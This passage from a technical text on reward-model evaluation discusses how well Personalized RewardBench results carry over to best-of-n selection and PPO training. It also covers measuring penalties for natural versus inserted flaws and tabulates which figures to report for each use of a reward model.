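Results from Personalized RewardBench suggest that good performance on deliberately bad answers may not carry over to selecting answers or training a policy. Ma and colleagues used the six scalar reward models to select from 16 answers by a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and to train that policy with PPO. The reward models' ranking on the benchmark correlated at only 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-16 selection and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Those correlations are higher than the two rival benchmarks',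 but they are still low, and six models are too few for a firm conclusion. InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate of the six on the benchmark but came second in both uses. One possible reason for the mismatch is that a strong model's deliberate failures differ from a small model's ordinary ones.

A tester can check for this by repairing natural flaws. The tester collects answers in which the policy omitted the warning on its own, adds the warning with a minimal edit, and measures the rise in score. If deleting a warning lowers the score by 0.3 points and adding a missing one raises it by about 0.3, the estimate probably applies to the policy's own mistakes. A rise of only 0.05 would mean that the inserted flaw overstates the penalty for those mistakes. For a flaw that appears in 1% of answers, collecting 50 natural cases requires about 5,000 samples and a reliable way to find the flawed ones.

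The tester should also compare the rewards for unedited flawed answers with those for clean answers to the same prompts. Other features that accompany the flaw can give this difference in reward the opposite sign from δ.

### Which figure to report

| Use of the reward model | Figure to report |
|---|---|
| PPO | δ/σ, with σ from the current policy, and the average score gap between naturally flawed and clean responses |
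| GRPO | Change in advantage when a flawed copy replaces its original, and the share of groups that contain both flawed and clean responses |
| Best-of-n selection | Change in selection probability at the n in use |
| Pairwise judging during training | Change in win rate against unrelated responses from the policy |
| Filtering with a threshold | Detection rate and false-alarm rate at that threshold |
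| Finding out whether a scalar model reacts to the flaw at all | Matched rate and average drop, next to the same figures for harmless edits |
| Finding out whether a generative judge can recognise the flaw | Side-by-side detection rate in both orders, next to the rate for harmless edits |

Side-by-side tests are still useful for diagnosis. If a generative judge compares the ibuprofen answers with and without the warning and can't explain why the warning matters, it may lack the medical knowledge. If it explains the drug interaction correctly but misses the omission when it reads the flawed answer alone, it has the knowledge but doesn't apply it unprompted. The developer can then add a question about drug interactions to the judge's instructions and test it again on single answers.
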